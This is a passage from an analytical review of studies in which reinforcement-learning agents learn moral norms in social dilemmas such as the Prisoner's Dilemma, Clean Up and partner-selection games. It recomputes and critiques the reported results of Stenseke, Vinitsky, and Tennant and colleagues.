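The figures appear to be deaths per day divided by five, as in Stenseke's graphs. On that scale, about 15 selfish agents died each day, 11 under praise and blame, and 9 with the mixed reward. Selfish agents did worse with exemplars, presumably because the agents they copied were the most selfish.

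Stenseke had not expected praise and blame to do only slightly better than no learning at all. He explains this partly by the reckless self-sacrifice that praise encouraged, and the rules for rescues show how much such recklessness costs. Each time an agent falls in, the program draws a stream level *s* at random between −1 and 1, and a rescue succeeds with probability (1 − *s*)/2. Since a failure kills two agents, the expected number of deaths from an attempt is

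$$2 \times \frac{1+s}{2} = 1 + s$$

If nobody attempts a rescue, one agent dies, so an attempt saves lives on average only if *s* is below 0. If agents always attempt a rescue, the average over all stream levels is one death per fall, the same as if they never did. If they attempt one only when *s* is below 0, the average is 0.75 deaths per fall.

Stenseke's agents learn and face a dilemma. The designer decided in advance what earns praise and built this into their reward. Although Stenseke writes about virtues, this reward can also count as a norm. Tennant and colleagues classify a reward for cooperating with everyone as an "internal norm", even though they call it the virtue of kindness, and Stenseke's reward for helping whoever asks is hardly different.

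A better reason to think that something was still missing is that learning was not the only process that changed the agents' traits. When an agent died, the program replaced it with one that had the average traits of two others or, in 5 per cent of cases, random traits. Even in the population that did not learn, selection pushed average courage down to −0.45 in one run, so the death rates reflect inheritance as well as learning.

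The agents also don't take into account how others have behaved, so they can learn to be generous in general, but not to be generous only towards those who have been generous. Finally, all agents in a run had the same kind of reward. Stenseke expected freeloaders to exploit selfless agents in a mixed population, but he did not test this.

### Learning what others punish

A designer can also leave the content of the norm unspecified. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave agents a way to learn what their group disapproves of and an incentive to join in disapproving.

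In one of their two games, agents eat berries of three colours and can replant berry patches in any colour. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of all the berries, so the group does best if it plants only one. But planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, and half the agents get twice the usual reward from red berries while the other half get it from green. None gets extra for blue. Agents take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey when they eat, so others can recognise free-riders. They can punish each other with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards removes it from the game for 25 steps and takes away 10 points.

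All agents see every opportunity to punish and whether somebody took it. Each agent trains a neural network on this record to predict whether the group would punish the behaviour it is currently seeing. The agent then earns a bonus for punishing when the network predicts that punishment is likely, and loses twice that amount for punishing when it doesn't. Agents get no bonus for obeying the norm, but they learn to obey it because being hit by the punishment beam lowers their reward.

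In 20 runs, the most common colour came to make up more than half of the berries on average, and the groups earned more than groups of ordinary learners. Total punishment stayed about the same, so the improvement must have come from a change in who received it. The other game was a version of Clean Up in which agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to remove. Groups also earned more in that game, but with more punishment.

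The agents do not always arrive at a good norm. If they happen to plant many blue berries early on and punish those who plant nothing, their networks learn to approve of planting blue, and the group can get stuck with that norm. For the same harvest, a field of blue berries gives every agent the ordinary reward, while a field of red berries gives half of the agents twice as much. Under the blue norm, the group gets a third less reward than it could have had, and no agent is better off.

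The norm also weakened when agents kept updating their networks throughout training. Rewards rose early and then fell, so in the main experiments Vinitsky and colleagues stopped updating the networks after 50 million steps. They suspect that once agents no longer do something, the networks get no more examples of it and stop treating it as forbidden. This resembles the drift of vengefulness in Axelrod's game.

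These agents learn in a social dilemma, and the designers fixed part of their reward beforehand. That part rewards them for punishing as the group does, which works equally well for any rule. The designers therefore didn't give the agents a moral norm, and the study is not a counterexample. Vinitsky and colleagues mention an earlier study by Köster and colleagues (2022) that could be a counterexample, because its designers wrote the classification of approved and disapproved behaviour by hand. But Vinitsky and colleagues also cite it as an example of research on "silly rules", which neither help nor harm anyone directly, so it is doubtful how far it concerned moral norms.

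### Inferring norms from what others avoid

Agents can infer norms from evidence other than punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that do this by watching others act against their own interest. If a hungry agent walks past an apple on somebody else's land, there may be a rule against taking it.

The agents assume that everybody follows the same norms and update their belief in each possible norm with Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent would walk past the apple 90 per cent of the time if there were such a norm and 20 per cent if there weren't. Each time an observer sees an agent walk past, the odds in favour of the norm rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. An observer that starts with a belief of 5 per cent reaches 19 per cent after one observation, 52 after two, 83 after three and 96 after four. Vinitsky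 and colleagues' agents, by contrast, need millions of steps of trial and error.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan placed one newcomer among three experienced agents in a world with apple orchards, private territories and a river that someone has to clean. The experienced agents followed up to five norms, such as a duty for cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent polluted. The newcomer considered 68 possible norms. With all five in force, it had recognised about 83 per cent of them after 300 steps, but only about 32 per cent of the roughly 13 norms it believed in were real. For instance, newcomers concluded that they must not move while the river was more than 55 per cent polluted, because they had never seen anyone do so. The river never got that dirty, since others kept cleaning it.

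When three newcomers with no norms met, they also converged on shared beliefs, although nobody punished anyone. Each tried out norms it only half believed in, and the others took this as evidence for those norms. Many of the resulting norms served no purpose. Agents incur an internal penalty for breaking any norm they believe in, which stabilises useless norms as well as useful ones.

The study came out after the 2023 claim and so cannot refute it, but it does test norms given in advance. Groups whose experienced members followed all five norms earned more and kept more of their orchards alive than groups without norms. But the experienced agents were certain of the norms from the start and planned their actions around them. Only the newcomer learned about the norms, which it had to infer.

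### How narrow the gap was

Taken literally, Tennant and colleagues' claim is false. Stenseke had given learning agents a moral standard in their reward before 2023, and so had the study of Clean Up. Some studies of the "public civility game" may be further cases. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) describe this game in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*. Agents find rubbish in their way and must learn to take it to a bin instead of throwing it at others. The review classifies some of the studies as based on rules or norms. Whether the game is a social dilemma depends on whether all agents gain when they all use the bin.

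These examples would not contradict the claim if it covered only pairs of agents that repeatedly play a standard dilemma such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the narrower claim would be less interesting, because there is no obvious reason a moral reward should matter more in a game with two moves than in one with bridges or rivers. The simpler games mainly make results easier to explain and compare.

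Elsewhere in the paper, Tennant and colleagues claim more cautiously that, "to our knowledge", nobody had modelled different kinds of moral agent learning against one another in such dilemmas. The earlier studies are consistent with this claim. Each of Stenseke's populations had a single kind of reward, and the agents in McKee and colleagues' diverse populations (2020) differed in their social preferences, not in whether they valued outcomes or obeyed rules. The review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik also supports the claim. They found that researchers on ethical learning agents rarely used the same test settings, and generally compared their agents with agents that had no ethics rather than with agents that followed a different ethical theory. However, their search required terms such as "machine ethics" or "value alignment", so it could have missed studies that described the same thing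 in terms of social preferences.

The missing comparison matters to anyone who has to choose a norm before deploying an agent. Research on emergence can identify which norms a group might reach after long training, and the blue berries example shows that the group may reach a bad one. A deployed agent starts with the norm its designer chose, and it may meet agents with a different norm or none. Stenseke's rescuers show that a norm can achieve little even when everyone shares it, but they don't show how its followers would fare among selfish agents. Tennant and colleagues warn that building in one moral theory without considering how it interacts with others could produce agents that exploit their partners or cannot defend themselves. To find out which norms carry that risk, researchers have to let agents with different norms learn in the same games, against partners who may not share their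 norms.

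## Moral norms given in advance as rewards: the 2023 study by Tennant and colleagues

To compare moral norms, Tennant and colleagues gave five kinds of Q-learner a reward based on a moral theory and let them learn against one another. A sixth kind, the Selfish agent, learned only from the game's payoffs. Every kind played against every other kind and its own, for a total of 21 pairings. Each pair played 10,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Volunteer's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt, and the researchers repeated each experiment 100 times with different random numbers. For their main results, they recorded what the two agents did in the last round, when neither was still exploring.

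### The five moral rewards

- The Utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs.
- The Deontological agent loses 5 points if it defects on a partner that cooperated in the previous round. Otherwise it gets 0.
- The Virtue-kindness agent gets 5 points whenever it cooperates and 0 when it defects.
- The Virtue-equality agent's reward depends on how similar the two payoffs are. If they are $P_1$ and $P_2$, the reward is

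$$1 - \frac{|P_1 - P_2|}{P_1 + P_2}$$

- The Virtue-mixed agent's reward is a weighted average of equality and kindness. The kindness bonus is 1 here instead of 5, so that both parts lie between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, each part had a weight of one half.

The names come from three traditions in ethics. Utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham judge an action by how much it adds to everyone's welfare, deontologists such as Immanuel Kant by whether it conforms to a duty, and virtue ethicists such as Aristotle by the character it expresses. Tennant and colleagues also call the Deontological agent's norm external, because it comes from society, and the kindness agent's norm internal. The program does not reflect this distinction, since the designers supply both rewards in the same way. A more important difference is that the Utilitarian and equality rewards depend on payoffs, while the Deontological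 and kindness rewards depend only on what the players do.

Two of the rewards match assessment rules from research on reputation. The kindness agent earns its bonus for exactly the actions that count as good under image scoring. If a partner counts as bad after defecting, the Deontological reward corresponds to simple standing, because it penalises only refusing to help a good partner. None of the rewards corresponds to stern judging, which would also penalise cooperating with a defector.

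Tennant and colleagues set the bonus and the penalty at 5 points to give a strong signal, close to the largest payoff in the games. But the size makes no difference for the Deontological and kindness agents, because they receive no other reward. Doubling the size would double all their Q-values and leave the order of the actions unchanged.

### What the rewards determine before any learning

The table shows what each agent receives for one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

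| Agent | Both cooperate | It cooperates, the other defects | It defects, the other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Virtue-equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Virtue-mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

(The Deontological agent is missing because its reward depends on the partner's previous move, not on the current one.)

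In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Utilitarian agent, whose reward is both players' combined payoff, gets 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting if its partner cooperates, and 5 and 4 if its partner defects. Cooperating is likewise better whatever the partner does in the Volunteer's Dilemma (8 against 7, and 7 against 2) and the Stag Hunt (10 against 5, and 5 against 4). Kindness and mixed agents also do better by cooperating in every case. These three kinds of agent don't face a social dilemma, because their rewards give them no incentive to defect.

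The equality reward turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game. The agent gets 1 if it makes the same move as its partner and 0.4 if it doesn't, so mutual defection earns as much as mutual cooperation. The figures are the same in the Stag Hunt, but in the Volunteer's Dilemma the reward for different moves is about 0.57.

Several of the study's most striking results follow from these numbers. If two agents each do better by cooperating whatever the other does, both will cooperate once they learn this. If one of them is Selfish and the game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, it will defect and exploit the other. Beyond this, the simulations show only that Q-learning found the better action within 10,000 rounds.

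Even that depended on how much the agents explored. In an appendix, Tennant and colleagues describe a test in which agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma against their own kind and acted at random 5 per cent of the time throughout, instead of starting with entirely random play. Pairs of Utilitarian agents ended up in each of the four possible combinations of moves in about a quarter of the runs, although cooperating was always better for both. Pairs of Deontological agents and pairs of kindness agents still cooperated.

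The sign of the rewards probably explains this difference. A Utilitarian agent's rewards are all positive, so without much exploration it tends to stick with whichever action it tries first. When a Deontological agent first defects on a cooperator, the Q-value of defecting falls below 0, so the agent immediately favors cooperating. A kindness agent gets no reward for defecting, so it has no reason to do it again. The agents therefore learned more easily from rewards for following a rule than from a reward for good outcomes, for reasons that have little to do with ethics.

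### Results in the three games

The Utilitarian, Deontological, kindness and mixed agents behaved almost identically, so the table groups them as "cooperative types". The percentages are shares of the 100 runs.

| Pair | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative types | both cooperate: 100% | both cooperate: 100% | both cooperate: 100% |
| Selfish and a cooperative type | Selfish exploits the other: 100% | Selfish exploits the other: 56–57% | both cooperate: over 55%; Selfish exploits the other: up to 43% |
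| Two Selfish agents | both defect: 100% | both cooperate: 21% | both defect: 36% |
| Selfish and Virtue-equality | both defect: 100% | both cooperate: 34% | both cooperate: 45%; both defect: 42% |
| Two Virtue-equality agents | both defect: 50% | both defect: 40% | both defect: 48% |

Tennant and colleagues note that in the Volunteer's Dilemma, even the Selfish agent cooperated with a cooperative partner in over 40 per cent of runs. They attribute this to the payoffs, which remove fear as a motive. But a Selfish agent whose partner always cooperates earns 5 by defecting and only 4 by cooperating, so it should defect every time to maximise its own reward. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating with such a partner earns 5 and defecting earns 4, yet the Selfish agent defected in up to 43 per cent of runs. In both games, it learned the higher-reward action only slightly more often than chance.

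A likely reason is that all agents begin by playing at random. Against a random partner, both actions earn the same on average in these two games, so the action a Selfish agent comes to favor depends on chance. By the time the partner cooperates reliably, the Selfish agent has largely stopped trying the other action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more from the first round, and Selfish agents always learned to defect.

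The appendix supports this explanation. When Tennant and colleagues paired the Selfish agent with a partner that always cooperated from the start, the agent learned to exploit that partner in the Volunteer's Dilemma and to cooperate in the Stag Hunt. Incomplete learning therefore explains Selfish agents' cooperation in the Volunteer's Dilemma better than their partners' morality does.

Tennant and colleagues give the range of 56 to 57 per cent for exploitation by "a Selfish or Virtue-equality agent", but it probably describes the Selfish agent. They write that there was little exploitation among non-selfish agents in this game. The equality agent also exploited cooperative types in only 15 to 20 per cent of runs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 13 per cent in the Stag Hunt.

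### What exploitation means in each game

Exploitation here means that one agent defects while the other cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an exploited agent earns 1 and could earn 2 by defecting too. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it earns 2 and would earn only 1 by defecting. Even a selfish agent would therefore do best by cooperating with a defector in this game, so the exploitation of moral agents in it doesn't show that their morality made them vulnerable. In the Stag Hunt, the exploiter earns less than it would by cooperating.

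The Prisoner's Dilemma is the clear case, though whether an agent fails to protect itself there depends on whose standard one applies. When a Utilitarian agent cooperates with a defector, the total payoff is 5, and if it defected too, the total would fall to 4. A kindness agent gets its 5 points for cooperating however its partner behaves. Neither agent is trying and failing to protect itself, because the Utilitarian agent's reward gives its own payoff no more weight than its partner's, and the kindness agent's reward ignores payoffs altogether. A designer who wants an agent to look after its user's interests has to include those interests in the reward.

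Tennant and colleagues also added up three measures of the pair's outcomes over all 10,000 rounds: the total payoff, the equality of the payoffs and the lower of the two payoffs. Combinations of the four cooperative types did best on all three measures.

The pairs ended up further apart than these sums suggest, because the sums include the long period of exploration. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total for a round is 4 points plus 1 for each player who cooperates. Over a whole run, half of an agent's moves are random on average, so an agent that otherwise always cooperates does so in about 75 per cent of rounds, and one that otherwise always defects still cooperates in about 25 per cent. Two cooperative agents therefore collect about 55,000 points between them over the run, and two Selfish agents about 45,000. In the last round, the cooperative pair collects 6 points and the Selfish pair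 4.

### Why equality agents defect

The agents that aimed at equality did worse on the equality measure than the cooperative types. Tennant and colleagues explain that these agents' Q-values had not settled after 10,000 rounds. In runs extended to 50,000 rounds, equality agents learned to cooperate fully with Utilitarian, Deontological and kindness partners.

The learning rate makes this plausible. Suppose an agent gets the same reward every round. Its estimate then has to climb from 0 to ten times that reward, because the discount factor is 0.90, and after *n* updates it has covered a share of

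$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.10)^n$$

of the distance. If the updates were spread evenly over the eight Q-values, each would receive 1,250 of them in 10,000 rounds and reach about 71 per cent of its final value. In 50,000 rounds each would reach 99.8 per cent.

While its partner still plays at random, an equality agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns an average of 0.7 whether it cooperates or defects. If its estimated value for defecting happens to rise above its estimate for cooperating, the agent defects more often, and the estimate for defecting continues to rise while the other lags behind. Tennant and colleagues examined the last 20 moves of equality agents paired with Utilitarian ones. In 9 per cent of runs the equality agent always defected. In 11 per cent it sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected after a round of mutual cooperation. An agent that has stopped exploring can switch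 like this only if its two estimates are so close that single updates change their order, so the switching is direct evidence that the agent was still learning.

A higher learning rate might have helped as much as longer runs. Tennant and colleagues report that they chose the smallest value they had tried because the learning rate made no difference, but they had tested this only on pairs of Selfish agents.

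Slow learning cannot explain why two equality agents defect on each other in half of the runs. Swapping the two moves leaves their rewards unchanged, so the rewards give them no reason to prefer cooperation, and a pair that learns to match would be expected to defect half the time. The 40 and 48 per cent in the other games are roughly compatible with this, since chance alone typically shifts such a figure by about 5 percentage points over 100 runs, and some pairs may have failed to match. With a Selfish partner, defecting is the better move for an equality agent because it brings a reward of 1 instead of 0.4.

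According to the appendix, equality agents became fully cooperative in every run after 50,000 rounds, but this can hold only with cooperative partners. More training corrects an equality agent's mistakes, but its reward is still the same whether both players get 3 points or both get 2.

### The Deontological agent after a defection

Tennant and colleagues describe the Deontological agent as following a norm of conditional cooperation. People usually understand this norm to mean both cooperating with those who cooperate and withholding cooperation from those who don't. The reward includes only the first part. After its partner has defected, the agent gets 0 whether it cooperates or defects.

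The Q-learning update shows what this agent learns. All eight Q-values start at 0, and no reward is ever positive. Cooperating always brings a reward of 0, so if the best value in the next state is 0, the update is

$$Q \leftarrow 0 + 0.01 \times (0 + 0.90 \times 0 - 0) = 0$$

The value of cooperating stays at 0 in every state, so the best value in every state also stays at 0 and the condition continues to hold. After the partner has cooperated, defecting earns a reward of −5, so its value becomes negative as soon as the agent tries it. After the partner has defected, defecting and cooperating get the same update, and both values stay at exactly 0 for the whole run.

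When two Deontological agents play each other, exploration soon leads both to cooperate in the same round. The penalty then keeps them cooperating until one of them explores again. Their full cooperation therefore also follows from the reward.

With a partner that keeps defecting, the agent faces an exact tie between two values, so its behaviour depends on how the program breaks ties. Tennant and colleagues do not state a rule for this, and their results differ. In the appendix, they pair the Deontological agent with a fixed agent that always defects. Both agents defect in the last round in half of the runs, and Tennant and colleagues attribute this to a reward that lets the Deontological agent play randomly against a defector. But in the main experiments, a Selfish learner that had also come to defect every time exploited the Deontological agent in 100 per cent of runs.

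If the program broke ties at random, the Deontological agent should have defected on the Selfish learner in about half of the runs as well. If the program always chose cooperation in a tie, the fixed defector should have exploited the agent every time. Since neither rule produces both results, it is a fairly safe inference that the two sets of experiments handled ties differently or that the paper describes one of the results inaccurately. The code, which Tennant has published on GitHub, should settle the question. Until someone checks it, the figure of 100 per cent should not count as an effect of the norm, because the norm permits defection in the situation where the agent is said never to defect.

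The tie also affects how to read the Deontological agent's own score. The agent can break its norm only when its partner has just cooperated, so the norm is easiest to keep with partners that defect. If the agent breaks the norm only when it explores, then with a partner that always cooperates except when it explores, the agent breaks the norm about 1,670 times in 10,000 rounds and loses about 8,300 points. With a partner that always defects except when it explores, it breaks the norm about 830 times and loses about 4,200 points. In the appendix, Tennant and colleagues report that this agent, like the Utilitarian one, gets a smaller moral reward with Selfish partners, and they conclude that playing better morally goes with a higher payoff. This conclusion does not fit how the Deontological agent's reward is defined.

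### What a duty to retaliate would change

Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their norms to promote cooperation, and that agents might behave differently under a norm of defecting to punish defectors.

Suppose a Selfish agent's partner cooperates after cooperation and retaliates against a defection with probability *p*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains the Selfish agent 1 point now. The partner's next move is worth 2 points more to it if the partner cooperates, and the discount factor reduces this to 1.8. Defecting is therefore a mistake if

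$$1.8\,p > 1$$

or if the partner retaliates more than about 56 per cent of the time. A Deontological agent that breaks ties at random retaliates half of the time, which is not quite enough. Its Selfish partner gains 1 point from each defection and loses 0.9.

An agent that always retaliates plays tit for tat, and a Selfish partner should then cooperate, because it loses 1.8 points each time it defects. In the appendix, however, the Selfish learner defected in every run even against tit for tat. It presumably learned about the immediate gain but not about the later loss in time. With these settings, a duty to retaliate would have limited the moral agent's losses, earning it 2 points a round instead of 1, but it probably would not have taught Selfish partners to cooperate.

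Such a duty would also have made moral agents less cooperative with each other. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, its partner retaliates in the next round, and they take turns defecting until another accident occurs. When accidents are rare, such a pair spends only a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half taking turns defecting. Two learners with this norm would finish exploring in one of these patterns, more or less at random. The more permissive Deontological reward avoids this because an agent may respond to a defection by cooperating.

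### Combining two virtues

The mixed agent was meant to represent the idea that a virtuous character has several virtues at once. With equal weights it behaved like a pure kindness agent, and Selfish partners exploited it just as much.

Against a defector, a mixed agent that puts weight *w* on equality receives 0.4*w* + (1 − *w*) for cooperating and *w* for defecting, so it should start to defect when *w* exceeds 0.625. Tennant and colleagues tested weights in steps of 0.2 against a Selfish partner and found that only weights above 0.8 changed the agent's behaviour, making it act like a pure equality agent. The difference between 0.625 and 0.8 again suggests slow learning. While the Selfish partner still plays at random, an agent with a weight of 0.8 earns an average of 0.76 by cooperating and 0.56 by defecting, so it first learns to cooperate and later has to unlearn this.

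No weight produces an agent that combines the strengths of both virtues within the 10,000 rounds, for example by cooperating reliably with cooperators and defending itself against defectors. In principle, any weight between 0.625 and 1 would reward this behaviour. At a weight of 0.8, an agent facing a cooperator gets 1 for cooperating and 0.32 for defecting, while an agent facing a defector gets 0.52 for cooperating and 0.8 for defecting. Unlike the pure equality agent, it would also prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The reward therefore allows this behaviour, but the learners in the 2023 study did not find it.

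### Criticism of moral rewards

*Learning Machine Morality* (2023) defends the general approach of combining principles that designers choose in advance with learning from experience. Its three examples are intrinsic rewards based on moral theories, AI systems guided by written principles, and learning under safety constraints. This combination lets a designer state a principle such as "do not defect on a cooperator" without working out the right action in every situation.

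Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) are more critical in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*. They object that single-reward methods compress different moral considerations into one number, which hides conflicts between them and encourages agents to score well without achieving the reward's purpose. They also object that rule-based methods handle ambiguous or changing situations poorly and do not produce lasting habits. Their paper sets out a research programme and contains no experiments, but the 2023 study provides some evidence on both objections.

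The equality agent can satisfy its measure but miss the measure's purpose. Two equality agents that always defect score perfectly on equality, although each would earn 50% more if both cooperated. The mixed agent supports the objection to adding up different values, because its behaviour depends on the scale of each part, and no moral argument determines which scale is correct. If Tennant and colleagues had left the kindness bonus at 5, the weight at which the agent should defend itself would have been about 0.89 instead of 0.625.

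Ghasemi and Crowley recommend keeping each value as a separate number. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this would show where equality and kindness conflict. Against a cooperator, cooperating scores higher on both. But against a defector, cooperating scores 0.4 on equality and 1 on kindness, while defecting scores 1 on equality and 0 on kindness. The agent still has to choose a move, and someone has to decide which value matters more. Ghasemi and Crowley accept that the choice among such policies remains open, and they ask whether standard reinforcement learning can avoid reducing everything to a single number.

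Their objection to rules applies less directly to the Deontological agent, because it concerns rules that designers impose as constraints on an agent's actions, whereas this agent learns from a penalty. But the agent's norm leaves a situation undecided, and its behaviour there depends on a programming detail. This happens because the norm is incompletely specified, and the same gap in a constraint would cause the same problem.

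Ghasemi and Crowley propose testing whether an agent has a lasting disposition by changing its partner or its incentives after training. Tennant and colleagues tested each agent only with the partner it had learned with, so they cannot say whether its behaviour would last. The kindness agent would probably pass Ghasemi and Crowley's test, since neither its partner nor the payoffs affect its reward. It would then keep cooperating with every Selfish agent it met, so a lasting disposition does not prevent exploitation. Ghasemi and Crowley pay little attention to this problem.

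A more promising extension that Tennant and colleagues suggest is to mix moral rewards with the agent's own payoff. The effect depends on the choice of moral reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always gains 1 point, mixing cannot make a kindness agent more selective about its partners, because the agent cooperates with everyone when its own payoff has a weight below five sixths and defects on everyone when the weight is higher.

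If the Deontological agent puts even a tiny weight on its own payoff, the tie breaks, and it does better by defecting against a partner that keeps defecting. As long as that weight is below five sixths, the penalty still stops it from defecting on a cooperator. It would then cooperate with the other moral agents and defend itself against Selfish ones, which none of the five agents in the 2023 study did reliably. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi later studied mixed populations instead of pairs in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*. Researchers have also used Deontological and Utilitarian rewards to train language models.

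## Mixed populations that choose their partners

In the 2023 study, agents had to keep playing with the partner the program assigned them, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma a Selfish learner always exploited a cooperative one. Letting agents choose their partners is an obvious remedy. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi tried this with purely selfish learners in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), and most of the learners eventually cooperated. In 2024, Tennant and colleagues used a similar set-up for populations in which selfish, moral and deliberately harmful agents learn together.

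### Selfish learners that pick their partners

In each round of the 2019 study, every agent picks another agent and plays one Prisoner's Dilemma with it. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Any number of agents may pick the same partner, and that partner cannot refuse.

Before choosing a partner, agents see what every other agent did in its latest game. Each agent uses one neural network to pick a partner and a second to decide whether to cooperate. The second network's only input is that partner's last move.

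A visible last move is a minimal form of reputation, since it has only two possible values and the next game overwrites it. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) also treats it as the agents' public reputation. No observer applies an assessment rule, so each learner has to work out for itself how to treat an agent that has just defected.

Defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating in the current game. But agents also play an additional game with everyone who picks them. If those partners cooperate, each invitation is worth 3 points to a cooperator. At the discount factor of 0.99, cooperating is therefore the better choice if it brings *k* more invitations in the next round and

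$$0.99 \times 3k > 1$$

One additional invitation every three rounds or so is enough. But if agents pick cooperators only to defect on them, an invitation is worth nothing to an agent that continues to cooperate. This helps explain why learning went through several phases:

- At first, agents picked partners almost blindly, so cooperating brought no advantage, and nearly all of them learned to defect.
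- From about episode 2,500, they picked agents that had just cooperated and defected on them.
- From about episode 5,000, this exploitation declined steeply, because more agents retaliated against partners that had recently defected.
- By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90 per cent of the partners that agents picked had cooperated in their last game.
- After about 15,000 episodes, the population was mostly stable. A large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents played tit for tat.

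Agents made 5 per cent of their moves at random, so even two agents whose strategy was always to cooperate would both do so in only about 95 per cent of games. When the program paired agents at random instead of letting them choose partners, they quickly learned to defect and never stopped.

Tit for tat differs here from its usual form because an agent retaliates for what its partner did to somebody else. Retaliating damages the agent's own reputation, as it does under image scoring. Anastassacos and colleagues observed that agents playing tit for tat lost invitations after punishing a defector, and that agents that always cooperated earned the most. These unconditional cooperators were second-order free-riders, since they relied on others to restrain defectors.

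When agents explored more, they went through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end. When they explored too little, they did not reach a cooperative state even in twice as many episodes.

### Why partner choice needs variety

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analysed a simpler kind of partner choice mathematically. Their agents learn whether to cooperate, but a fixed rule decides whether a pair stays together. If pairs always stay together or always separate, everyone ends up defecting. If they stay together only when both have cooperated, cooperation can increase, provided that the agents differ enough in how often they cooperate. For learners that play two rounds at a time, the condition is

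$$b \times \text{variance} > 2c$$

where *b* is what a partner's cooperation is worth, *c* is what an agent gains by defecting, and the variance measures how much the agents' cooperation rates differ. This variance cannot exceed one quarter, so *b* has to be more than eight times *c*. (The paper mentions only the weaker requirement that *b* exceed 4*c*.) In the 2019 game *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, so two rounds would not be enough, but the condition becomes easier to meet if agents play more rounds.

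An agent gains nothing by leaving a partner if all the others are the same. In the 2019 study, the first cooperators arose through random exploration, but populations with several moral types are varied from the start.

Agents may be able to cooperate with even less information than everyone's last move. Leung and colleagues found that a single observer per game significantly improved cooperation. In *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), learners with no information about new partners learned to defect in their first encounters and to reciprocate in later ones, leaving defectors and staying with cooperators.

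### Nine kinds of agent

Tennant and colleagues kept the payoffs, the two networks and the visible last move. Each population had 16 agents, which learned over 30,000 episodes. In each episode, every agent picked one partner, so the population played 16 games. The researchers ran each population 20 times.

The agents included a Selfish type and four "pro-social" types from the 2023 study: Utilitarian, Deontological, Virtue-equality and Virtue-kindness. Each pro-social type had an "anti-social" counterpart with a reversed reward.

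| Anti-social type | Counterpart | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Utilitarian | Utilitarian | minus the sum of both payoffs |
| Malicious Deontological | Deontological | 5 for defecting on a partner whose last move was to cooperate, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue-inequality | Virtue-equality | 1 if the two moves differ, 0 if they match |
| Virtue-aggression | Virtue-kindness | 5 for defecting, 0 for cooperating |

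(The inequality reward is the difference between the payoffs divided by their sum, which gives these values in this game.)

There were nine populations, one for each type of agent. Each had eight agents of that type and one agent of each of the other eight types. Every population contained at least four anti-social agents.

All agents in the 2019 study had a reason to look for cooperators, but the rewards here suggest that only some types do. A Selfish agent earns more with a cooperator whether it cooperates or defects. When a Utilitarian agent cooperates, the total is 6 if its partner also cooperates and 4 if its partner defects. A Malicious Deontological agent needs partners who have recently cooperated so that it can defect against them. Kindness and aggression agents get the same reward with any partner. Anti-Utilitarian agents prefer defectors because mutual defection gives the lowest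 total.

### Who cooperated

The table shows results for five of the nine populations. The lowest payoff is the average payoff of the worse-off player in a game.

| Majority type | Cooperation, whole population | Cooperation, Selfish agent | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | about 70% | fell to 10% | about 1.5 |
| Virtue-kindness | about 70% | slightly above chance | about 1.5 |
| Deontological | about 60% | slightly above chance | between 0.5 and 1 |
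| Virtue-equality | below 60% | nearly 40% | among the highest |
| Anti-Utilitarian | lowest of all | slightly above chance | between 0.5 and 1 |

Tennant and colleagues put the chance level of cooperation at 5 per cent, but half of an agent's random moves are defections. An agent that always intends to defect therefore cooperates in only 2.5 per cent of games.

Cooperation reached 70 per cent in the populations with Utilitarian and kindness majorities. Utilitarian agents learned slowly, and cooperation in their population stayed at about 60 per cent for the first 10,000 episodes. With a kindness majority, cooperation was high early on, dropped to 60 per cent around episode 9,000 and soon recovered.

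This level of cooperation does not show that moral agents influenced the others. In both populations, ten of the 16 agents were of types that learn to cooperate with nearly everyone (Utilitarian, Deontological and kindness). If those ten always cooperated, the equality and inequality agents cooperated half the time, and the rest always defected, the population would cooperate about 69 per cent of the time.

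Total payoffs depended only on the cooperation rate, because each game yields 2 points plus 2 for each player that cooperates. At 70 per cent cooperation, the 16 games of an episode yield about 77 points, compared with 96 if everyone cooperates and 32 if everyone defects.

The lowest payoff in a game is 3 if both players cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if only one defects. By this measure, two defectors do better than a defector and a cooperator, so a population with many cooperators can score badly if defectors exploit them.

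### How equality agents influence selfish ones

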